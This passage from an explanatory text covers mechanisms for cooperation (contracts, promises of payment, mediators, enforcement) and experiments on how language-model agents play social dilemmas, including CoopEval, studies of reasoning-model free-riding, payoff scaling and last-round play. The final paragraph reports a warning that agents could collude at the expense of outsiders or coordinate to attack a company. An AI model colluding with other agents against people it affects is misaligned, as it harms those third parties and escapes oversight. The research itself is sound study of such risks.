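Christoffersen and colleagues also tested whether learning agents find good contracts, in five games with two, four and eight agents. They compared contracts to separate training, to gifts, and to a central controller that learned to choose every agent's actions to raise the total reward.

Each contract was a rule with one adjustable number. In Cleanup, the number was a payment for each piece of waste an agent removed from the river. In Harvest, it was a charge for taking an apple with fewer than four others nearby, so that harmless picking went unpunished. In an investment game, each agent could invest up to 1 unit, and the group split a return of 1.2 per unit equally. With eight agents, an investor gets back 0.15 of each unit and loses 0.85, so a charge of more than 0.85 per unit withheld makes full investment the best choice. If an agent vetoes the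 contract, it binds nobody, so the agent can't benefit from the others' compliance.

In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of all three sizes reached the highest total with an ordinary learning method. The method did worse in Cleanup with four and eight agents. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that early in training the agents hadn't learned how to respond to a contract, so the proposer couldn't judge well what each contract was worth. They therefore designed a two-stage method called MOCA. For the first nine-tenths of training, MOCA imposes contracts at random, and the agents learn how to act under each one. It then freezes this behaviour and trains the agents only to propose and accept contracts.

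With MOCA, groups did at least as well as the central controller in Harvest, Cleanup and the ambulance game, and often much better, except in Harvest with two agents. Those two agents had so much space that they hardly competed, and they did best when trained separately. In the investment game, MOCA did worse than ordinary training with contracts. The controller can fall short of the best possible total because it has to search a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a group can beat it without reaching that total.

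The researchers also gave the agents a lot of help. They wrote the contracts by hand and had already worked out which behaviour was harmful, so the agents only had to find how much reward to transfer. In its second stage, MOCA consulted at most two other agents about each proposal, so training in the larger groups didn't require the unanimous consent that the theorem assumes.

### Promises that need no consent

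Contracts work partly because they need everyone's agreement. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, found that when each player can instead make binding promises of payment on her own before the game, outcomes are not always efficient, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and promises cost nothing to make.

Suppose Row and Column each promise the other 1.5 for cooperating. These promises produce the same payoff table as the contract. But Row can reduce her promise to 1.1 while Column's stays at 1.5. Column still does slightly better by cooperating, and mutual cooperation now gives her 2.4 and him 1.6. He has the same reason to reduce his promise. The undercutting stops only when both promise exactly 1. Each player then gets the same from cooperating as from defecting, so mutual defection is an equilibrium as well as mutual cooperation.

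A player can also use a promise of payment to commit herself to an action. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Their total payoff is highest, at 3, when Row swerves and Column goes straight, which gives Row 1 and Column 2. If Row goes straight and Column swerves, Row gets 2 and Column gets 0. Row promises to pay Column 20 if she swerves and he goes straight. Going straight is now dominant for her, so he has to swerve. She never has to make the payment, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

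The same trick prevents cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose exploiting a cooperator yields 3.5 instead of 3. Row promises Column 10 if she cooperates, which guarantees that she will defect, and 1.1 if she defects and he cooperates. He then gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates and she gets 2.4. Each player can secure nearly 2.5 this way, but mutual cooperation yields only 4 in total, so no promises can sustain it. With the standard payoffs, Row would get only 1.9, so the trick isn't worthwhile.

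### Promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues avoid these problems by limiting how much players can promise at once. In each round, every player may add a small, capped promise, either to pay another player or to destroy some of her own payoff. All promises are public and binding. Another round follows only if everyone agrees to continue. Otherwise, they play the game as modified by the promises made so far.

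With the standard payoffs and a cap of 0.25, Row and Column can each promise, in every round, to destroy another 0.25 of their own payoff if they defect against a cooperator. After five rounds, exploiting a cooperator yields only 1.75, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If either player promises anything else, both stop making promises and defect, for 1 each. This threat is credible because mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the cap is too small for one round of promises to change that. Neither has to destroy any payoff, since both cooperate in the end.

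Geffner and colleagues consider games with a Nash equilibrium that meets a technical condition, which they say the vast majority of equilibria meet. They prove that if the cap is small enough, the players can reach the highest total and divide it in any way that gives each of them more than that equilibrium does. They compare the process to disarmament talks, in which each side reduces its arsenal gradually to avoid becoming vulnerable. Gauthier's nations A and B could use this process if each could see what the other had given up.

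The result shows what the players can achieve, but doesn't guarantee that they will achieve it. After the five rounds, Row and Column are in an assurance game, so they could still both defect. They also have to choose among many possible divisions of the total. Geffner and colleagues suggest an equal division as a default, and argue that players whose interests coincide usually avoid a bad equilibrium.

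An outsider could also help the players for free by credibly promising 1.5 to anyone who cooperates with a defector. Cooperation then becomes dominant, so nobody defects and the outsider never has to pay. *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games* (Davoust and Rovatsos, 2020) cites an earlier result that an outsider can bring about an outcome for free only if it is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation isn't one in the original dilemma, so the outsider can do this only after the players' own promises have turned it into an assurance game.

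### Handing the choice to a mediator

A *mediator* is a third party who chooses for any players who delegate their decision to him. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, describe a mediator who sees only which players have delegated and follows a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, he can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Row's payoffs are then:

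| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating gives Row the same payoff as defecting if Column doesn't delegate, and a higher one if Column does. It always gives her more than cooperating on her own, so delegating is weakly dominant. But if each player expects the other to defect, neither has a reason to delegate, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

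This mediator exploits a player who cooperates without delegating, because it can't distinguish her from a defector. Its rule is similar to that of the program that cooperates only with copies of itself, but the players need to agree on a mediator instead of on the program's text.

Larger groups need a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates to it. In a three-player game that Tewolde and colleagues use, everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute to a common fund and 1 if nobody does. If one player withholds her contribution, she gets 2 and the others get 1. If the mediator contributes for the players who delegate whenever there are at least two of them, each player would prefer to be the one who stays out and gets 2. If it contributes only when all three delegate, a player who stays out gets 1 instead of 1.5, so each has reason to delegate if the others do. But under this rule, everyone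 loses the benefits of cooperation if one agent malfunctions or refuses to delegate.

Tewolde and colleagues report that, in any game, a mediator can support any outcome that all the players prefer to some Nash equilibrium. But a mediator couldn't get the cars to let the ambulance through, because it can only choose among the game's existing outcomes, and giving way without payment leaves the cars worse off.

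### Contracts for other moral aims

All these results measure success by total payoff or by whether everyone gains. Davoust and Rovatsos ask which other moral aims a contract can serve. They require the contract to lead self-interested agents to the morally best outcome, redistribute only what the game produces, and leave nobody worse off than they would be without it.

If the moral aim is the highest total, they prove that a suitable contract exists for every game, provided all players can predict how they would play without one. At the outcome with the highest total, each player gets what she would have had without the contract plus an equal share of the gain. The contract divides the total from every other outcome in the same proportions. In the standard game, this produces the table of 2, 1.5 and 1 at the start of this section. Row gets half of the total whatever happens, so she does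 best by making it as large as possible.

Davoust and Rovatsos say that this makes the chosen actions dominant, but that isn't always true. In Hi-Lo, the players already share every total equally, yet Lo is still the best reply to Lo. Hi becomes dominant under a different contract, in which a player who chooses Lo alone has to pay the other 1.5.

Other aims are harder to achieve. Suppose only Row has a choice. One option gives her 5 and Column 1, and the other gives her 3 and Column 2. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person, as John Rawls did, prefers the second option. Row prefers the first, and no contract can get Column more than 1, because the total is at most 6 and Row won't sign for less than 5. Davoust and Rovatsos prove that there are games like this for every moral aim that sometimes ranks a smaller total above a larger one.

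A contract can do some good if the players would otherwise fall short of the highest total, because it creates a gain to distribute, but that gain may be tiny. If a third option gave Row 5.1 and Column 0.8, Row would choose it, and a contract that moved her to the first option would add only 0.1 to the total. If Column received all of that gain, he would have 0.9, only a twelfth of the way from 0.8 to the 2 he would get under the fairest option. Davoust and Rovatsos show that this fraction can be arbitrarily small.

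Everyone has to prefer the contract to what would happen without it, so it preserves whatever advantages people already have. In the earlier example, Column can neither defect nor leave. Without a contract, Row exploits him, and she gets 3 while he gets 0. If she cooperates, the total rises to 4, and an equal division of the gain gives her 3.5 and him 0.5. Since mutual cooperation pays them 2 each, Column has to pay Row 1.5 to stop exploiting him. This contract meets all three of Davoust and Rovatsos's conditions, but most people would call it extortion. Gauthier's proviso would rule it out by changing the starting point, but Row has no self-interested reason to accept that change.

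### Enforcement

If nobody enforces the contract, Row can defect against Column, refuse to pay, and keep her 3. Her promise to pay is then no more binding than the robbers' oath. The agents that Christoffersen and colleagues trained couldn't break a contract, because the software that gave them their rewards also made the transfers. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that technical means could enforce short-lived agreements between software agents outside the laboratory too.

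For example, each player could deposit 1.5 before the game with a third party, who would hand over the deposit of anyone who defected. The players must then trust him not to keep the 3 units, just as they must trust a mediator to follow his announced plan. Binmore's remark that police and judges are players too applies to both. A computer program could hold the deposits, but someone still has to run it and tell it accurately who defected.

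Some contracts also require penalties that nobody could pay. To cover every possible game, the theorem allows penalties as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents valued each step at 99% of the one before, so the maximum penalty is 100 times the largest reward from a single step. An agent that owns much less than that has little to lose by defecting. In the standard game, a penalty of 1.5 is enough, and many other games probably need only modest penalties.

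### What the players must know and be able to pay

Whoever enforces a contract has to know who broke its terms. The theorem assumes that a contract can refer to everyone's actions, or at least that the enforcer can tell from the resulting situation who departed from the plan. The nations that can rearm in secret don't meet this condition, so a contract can't penalize either of them for hidden weapons.

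The players also have to know one another's payoffs. Suppose Row thinks that Column gets 1 without a contract and offers him terms worth 1.1, but Column would get 1.5 without one. Column rejects the offer, and both lose a deal that could have benefited them. Geffner and colleagues leave such private information to future work, as do Davoust and Rovatsos.

Finally, most of these results assume that a payment takes as much from the payer as it gives the recipient. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) explicitly assumes that outcomes can be expressed in dollars, which all the players value in the same way. This assumption fails for the prisoners in the original story, who can't transfer months in prison. Suppose each player loses 1.5 by making the payment but gains only 0.5 by receiving it. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, because a lone defector gets 1.5 instead of 2. But a lone cooperator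 now gets 0.5, less than the 1 he would get by defecting, so cooperation is no longer dominant.

### Who gets the gain

If all the agents belong to one owner, such as a fleet of robots, it may not matter that the proposer takes the entire gain. If they have different owners, Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers that a contract can make, and accept that this may reduce the total gain.

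*Cooperative Equilibrium* describes a procedure without a proposer. Each player names a deal, which specifies an action for each of them and a payment, and a backup action to take if the deals don't match. If Row and Column both name defection as their backup, naming the same deal is an equilibrium as long as it gives each of them at least 1. Neither has a first-mover advantage, but they again have to settle on one of many divisions, and each gets 1 if they fail.

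Gauthier's theory of bargaining would select the equal division. When payoff is transferable, every party can claim the whole gain, so equal relative concessions always mean equal shares. But Row could offer Column 1.1 and keep 2.9, so she needs a reason to offer him an equal share. She would have one if she could see that he was disposed to reject unfair offers, as a constrained maximizer is. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out this disposition as an empty threat, because Column would lose 0.1 by rejecting 1.1. So a contract can give straightforward maximizers a reason to cooperate, but a player who receives the offer may still do better by not being a straightforward maximizer.

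## What language-model agents do when the incentives change

A reinforcement learner discovers what a contract is worth by playing many training games. A language-model agent usually gets a written description of the rules, the payoffs and its goal, and has to work out the rest. Changing this agent's incentives usually means changing that description, which has an effect only if the model understands the change and acts on it.

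Early tests found large differences between models. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and seldom retaliated against occasional defections, whereas Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play against one another, simple strategies and people, and found that the models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated dilemma. Neither finding shows which change to the game would make a model cooperate.

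### A comparison of four mechanisms

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compare repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts by adding each to the same four games. The games include the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and the three-player game in which each player can contribute to a common fund.

In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but a seller who names 4 against 5 gets 6. At every price above 2, a seller gets more by naming 1 less than the other than by matching, so in the only equilibrium both name 2.

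In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while her partner decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if she invests and he shares, and 4 each if she doesn't invest and he doesn't share. If she invests and he keeps everything, he gets 20 and she gets nothing.

The players were six agents built from five language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the smaller Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was used both with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximize its own total points. They left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels so that the agents couldn't recall a textbook answer. They ran every combination of agents three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

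Under repetition, the same players had a stated 0.8 probability of meeting for another round, and each agent saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round. The simpler version gave each agent a record of its partner's recent games, and the fuller version added the recent games of that partner's opponents, and so on. In the mediator and contract conditions, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

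Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms except the plain record can support cooperation in the same strong sense. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, then under each of these mechanisms the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For mechanisms that rely on future rounds, this holds when another round is likely enough.

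The proof uses versions of the grim strategy. With reputation, each player starts out "good" and becomes "bad" if she fails to do her part in the better outcome when all her partners are good. A good player who punishes a bad one by defecting stays good. Players must know whom a partner defected against to apply this rule, so the proof needs the fuller record. The plain record still supports cooperation in a Nash equilibrium, but the threat of punishment may not be credible.

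Cutting the records off after three rounds also weakens the guarantee to a Nash equilibrium. The incentive is still sufficient in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gains an agent 1 and three rounds of punishment lose it about 1.95 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51). But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't predict that the agents will cooperate.

The table shows the agents' average payoff in each game, scaled so that 0 is the average if everyone defects and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, this figure is also the share of choices that were cooperative, because each act of cooperation adds 1 to the players' total payoff.

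| | Prisoner's dilemma | Common fund | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Reputation, plain record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
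| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

### Why the mechanisms differed in practice

Without a mechanism, every agent except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, cooperated about half the time but contributed to the common fund in only about a fifth of its choices.

Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but much less well in the common-fund game, where punishing a free rider also hurts the other contributor. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the common-fund game and the traveller's dilemma, even though they had been told they would probably meet the same players again.

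The results for reputation are harder to reconcile with the theory. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. They punished partners who had just defected by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. The theorem needs the fuller record, but agents cooperated less with it than with the plain one. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the agents saw fewer past rounds. It also worked better when another round was less likely, although a shorter future weakens the incentive to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories poorly, which could explain the results for longer records but not the effect of a shorter future.

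Contracts and mediators require less of an agent once somebody has made a good proposal. Cooperation was at least weakly dominant under 94% of proposed contracts in the common-fund game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that accepts such a contract doesn't have to predict what the others will do. With a mediator, players have to let it choose for them, and GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't, even when it was in their interest. This is the main reason mediators scored lower than contracts.

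A contract can raise the average payoff and still leave one party worse off. In the common-fund game, everyone gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. Under contracts, Claude averaged only 0.85, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Both figures are very uncertain because each combination was run only three times, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An average over all the agents doesn't show such losses, which would matter to an owner who sends out an agent to sign contracts.

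The ranking of the mechanisms also depends on the game. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt, in which the best equilibrium gives each player 5. The agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and about 4.9 with either kind of reputation. An agent in a stag hunt only needs assurance that its partner will cooperate. Contracts may be an unnecessarily complicated way to provide it, and they did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

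### Selection for higher payoffs

If users can choose among agents, they will presumably move to the ones that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this in a population that started with equal shares of the six agents. At each of 1,000 steps, agents with higher payoffs gained a larger share.

Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because it eliminated the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection raised the score to about 1. Under these mechanisms, the agents that cooperated reliably with one another earned the most, and those that failed to delegate or defected at random became less common. The simulation did not cover reputation, where agents keep changing partners.

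So competition between self-interested users doesn't have to undermine cooperation and can even strengthen it. But the simulation was limited to six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others, and Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built for a particular purpose to future work. In Probst's longer simulations of the repeated dilemma, evolution eventually favoured programs that exploit anyone who doesn't retaliate.

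### The reasons the agents gave

Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 read the reasoning that the agents wrote before choosing and mark which of 15 kinds of justification it contained. The most common were maximizing one's own payoff, which appeared in about 90% of decisions with the common fund, and looking for an equilibrium. Agents sometimes mentioned reciprocity under repetition but not under reputation. In 58% of decisions under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players. Without a mechanism, trust or the welfare of the group came up in only a few responses, all from Gemini.

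This evidence has weaknesses. Agents told to maximize their own points will naturally write about doing so, a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice, and GPT-5.2 judged its own reasoning as well as the other models'. But the agents' choices support the same conclusion. When the same agents played without the mechanisms, most of them defected almost every time, much as Kant's shopkeeper would stop being honest if honesty were bad for business.

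Tewolde and colleagues accept this, and call their approach "morality-agnostic" because it is meant to work even for agents that seek only their own good. They contrast it with moral fine-tuning and prompts that ask for generosity, both of which depend on users or developers choosing to apply them. Mechanisms also depend on somebody to keep the records or enforce the contracts, which the software did perfectly in the experiments.

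### How much depends on the instruction

The agents in CoopEval were told to maximize their own points, and they defected in single games. Models given no goal can behave quite differently, and some of the difference seems to depend on whether they are *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had sets of seven identical agents play a common-fund game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could spend a token to raise another member's payoff by 1 or lower it by 3. Each agent also received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's fund. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members, so if all seven were in one group, an agent got back about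 0.23 of each token it gave. The prompt described these rules but didn't suggest any goal.

Four ordinary models contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average and never free-rode, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, free-rode in 69% and 51% of their choices, respectively. According to Tewolde and colleagues, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also links reasoning to less cooperative play.

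More reasoning does not always produce more free-riding. A third reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode in 7% of its choices when set to reason briefly, in none at the medium setting, and in 30% at the highest. Its average contribution was also largest at the highest setting. Yet its average payoff there was 37, less than the 40 that everyone would get if nobody contributed, presumably because the agents punished one another so much. In CoopEval, Gemini and Qwen defected in single games even though they are not reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models, which could make the two kinds more alike.

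Another possible explanation is that the model wasn't given a goal. GPT-4o contributed more than two-thirds of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but usually kept what it could have contributed in CoopEval's single game, where it was instructed to maximize its own points. The games differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the instruction's effect.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, provide a cleaner test. To work out each model's strategy, they asked what it would do in the first round of a repeated dilemma and after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times each. They described the game neutrally and said the final reward was the total number of points. All five models mostly cooperated in the first round and always did so after mutual cooperation. When Pal and colleagues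 added one sentence, "Maximize your own number of points," Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always, while Llama 3.3 used the grim strategy and GPT-5 a noisy version of Pavlov.

Constant defection can lose points in a repeated game because the other player may reciprocate, so an instruction to maximize points doesn't by itself explain it. The agents in CoopEval had a similar instruction and cooperated in 77% of their choices in the repeated dilemma. Unlike the agents tested by Pal and colleagues, they knew how likely another round was, and most of them could reason before choosing instead of giving only a one-letter answer. Either difference might explain the higher cooperation, as might CoopEval's use of mostly newer models.

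Assigned attitudes also affect models differently. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested strategies that models produced when assigned an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Aggressive strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated less than 3% of the time, whatever the opponent. Those from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 41% of the time with one another and 63% of the time with cooperative strategies. Each model's neutral strategies usually cooperated with one another.

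All these games use points, and taking points from an unnamed player may not count as wronging anybody. A model's choices in them therefore don't show whether it would cheat a customer for the same gain, just as bluffing at poker doesn't show whether a person is dishonest in business. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* instead studies models in morally charged versions of such dilemmas.

### Changes that should matter and one that shouldn't

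An agent that responds well to incentives should cooperate less when it loses more points by cooperating or when the game is likely to end soon. Pal and colleagues tested language models for both responses. In one set of experiments, cooperating gave the other player 10 points and lowered the agent's payoff by between 0 and 10 points. Most models cooperated less as this loss increased, and GPT-5 came close to always defecting. Claude used the same strategy for every loss below 10 points.

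Pal and colleagues also lowered the probability of another round from 99% to 50%. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less, as one would expect, but Claude and Llama didn't change their play. This did no harm in Llama's case, because it used the grim strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation under that strategy is an equilibrium as long as the probability of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2.

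Claude's strategy was easier to exploit. It defected only after the other player had exploited it, and returned to cooperating after a round of mutual defection. A player who always defects against this strategy alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, instead of getting 3 every round by cooperating. She gains 2 in one round and loses 2 in the next, so defecting is better for her whenever the game might end before the next round.

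Multiplying every payoff by the same number should have no effect, because it changes only the unit of measurement. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with a ten-round dilemma in which agents tried to keep their penalties low. The penalties were 0 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for being exploited. Han and colleagues multiplied these by ten different numbers between 0.01 and 1,000 and had five models play against copies of themselves, in five languages. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten scales:

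| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

Every model's behaviour changed by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as they grew. Because the models moved in different directions, their average cooperation rate changed by only 15 percentage points, although three of the five models changed by more than that.

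The effect of scale also varied with the language of the prompt. Within each model, it was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the agent to maximize a reward, which may account for some of these differences.

Han and colleagues also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated *more* when told they were selfish. At larger scales, the instruction had the expected effect on Claude and Gemini and almost none on GPT, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. This may be because the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, in which a "cooperative" prisoner might be one who helps the police. But that wouldn't explain why the effect depends on the size of the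 numbers, and we can't identify the cause from the study's design.

These results make fines and rewards harder to use. In theory, a fine of 1.5 on payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is equivalent to a fine of 150 on payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. Han and colleagues did not test fines, but a designer who found that the smaller fine worked on a language model would still have to test the larger one.

### Cooperation in the last round

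A straightforward maximizer defects in a round she knows is the last, so how models act in that round can help distinguish those that cooperate for future payoffs from those that would cooperate anyway.

Pal and colleagues told their five models that they would play one another for exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The other four cooperated throughout, although each could have gained by defecting in the last round.

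In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found similar differences among 25 models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through the ninth round and never in the tenth. This resembles the best reply to a grim opponent in a game of known length. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, whereas people usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round.

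Opus acts as Gauthier's constrained maximizer would with a partner she trusts, and its written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso thinks cooperation may function as an end in itself for such models, but accepts that they may just not be inclined to work out what the last round implies. A habit of cooperating learned in training would produce the same behavior. A model may also stop cooperating when its instructions change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 59% of Affonso's final rounds, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, nearly always defected in CoopEval's single games, which also have no later rounds, after being told to maximize its own points.

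### From stated games to deployed agents

Such games give a company some evidence about how one of these models would act for it in negotiations. If a model defects when a contract makes cooperation the dominant strategy, it has failed to follow explicit incentives, and it will probably do no better with incentives it has to infer. But a high rate of cooperation in a test is weak evidence of what the model will do as a negotiator, because the rate varies with the instruction, the language, the opponents and even the unit of payment.

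Cooperation also varies between versions of a model. Across all of Affonso's tests of cooperation, the rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o Mini cooperated half the time, but GPT-5 Mini did so 6% of the time. The rate for Google's models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend is a safe guide to how the stronger models released since then behave.

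Deployed agents also face a different kind of task from those in the experiments, where the actions and payoffs were already specified and each choice took one step. An agent that buys supplies or shares a computer with other agents has to recognize that it is in a dilemma, guess what the others want, and decide what would count as defecting. Tewolde and colleagues did not test dilemmas that extend over many actions, like the apple-picking games used with reinforcement learners.

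Many deployed agents will be copies of the same model, which may help them cooperate without any mechanism. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperate with apparent copies of themselves because they infer that both will choose alike. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs.

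Suppose Row thinks there is a probability *m* that Column will make the same choice as she does. With the standard payoffs, she expects 2*m* if she cooperates and 3 − 2*m* if she defects, so cooperating looks better when *m* is above 3/4. Philosophers dispute whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because Row's choice has no effect on Column's. But if models reason this way, a large group of copies of one model could sustain cooperation that would break down among strangers.

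Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the same mechanisms that help them cooperate to collude at the expense of people whose interests they ignore, as pricing programs may already do. Agents might also coordinate to attack an outside company. None of the games in CoopEval includes an outsider who loses when the players cooperate, so an agent could get a perfect score and still join such an attack.
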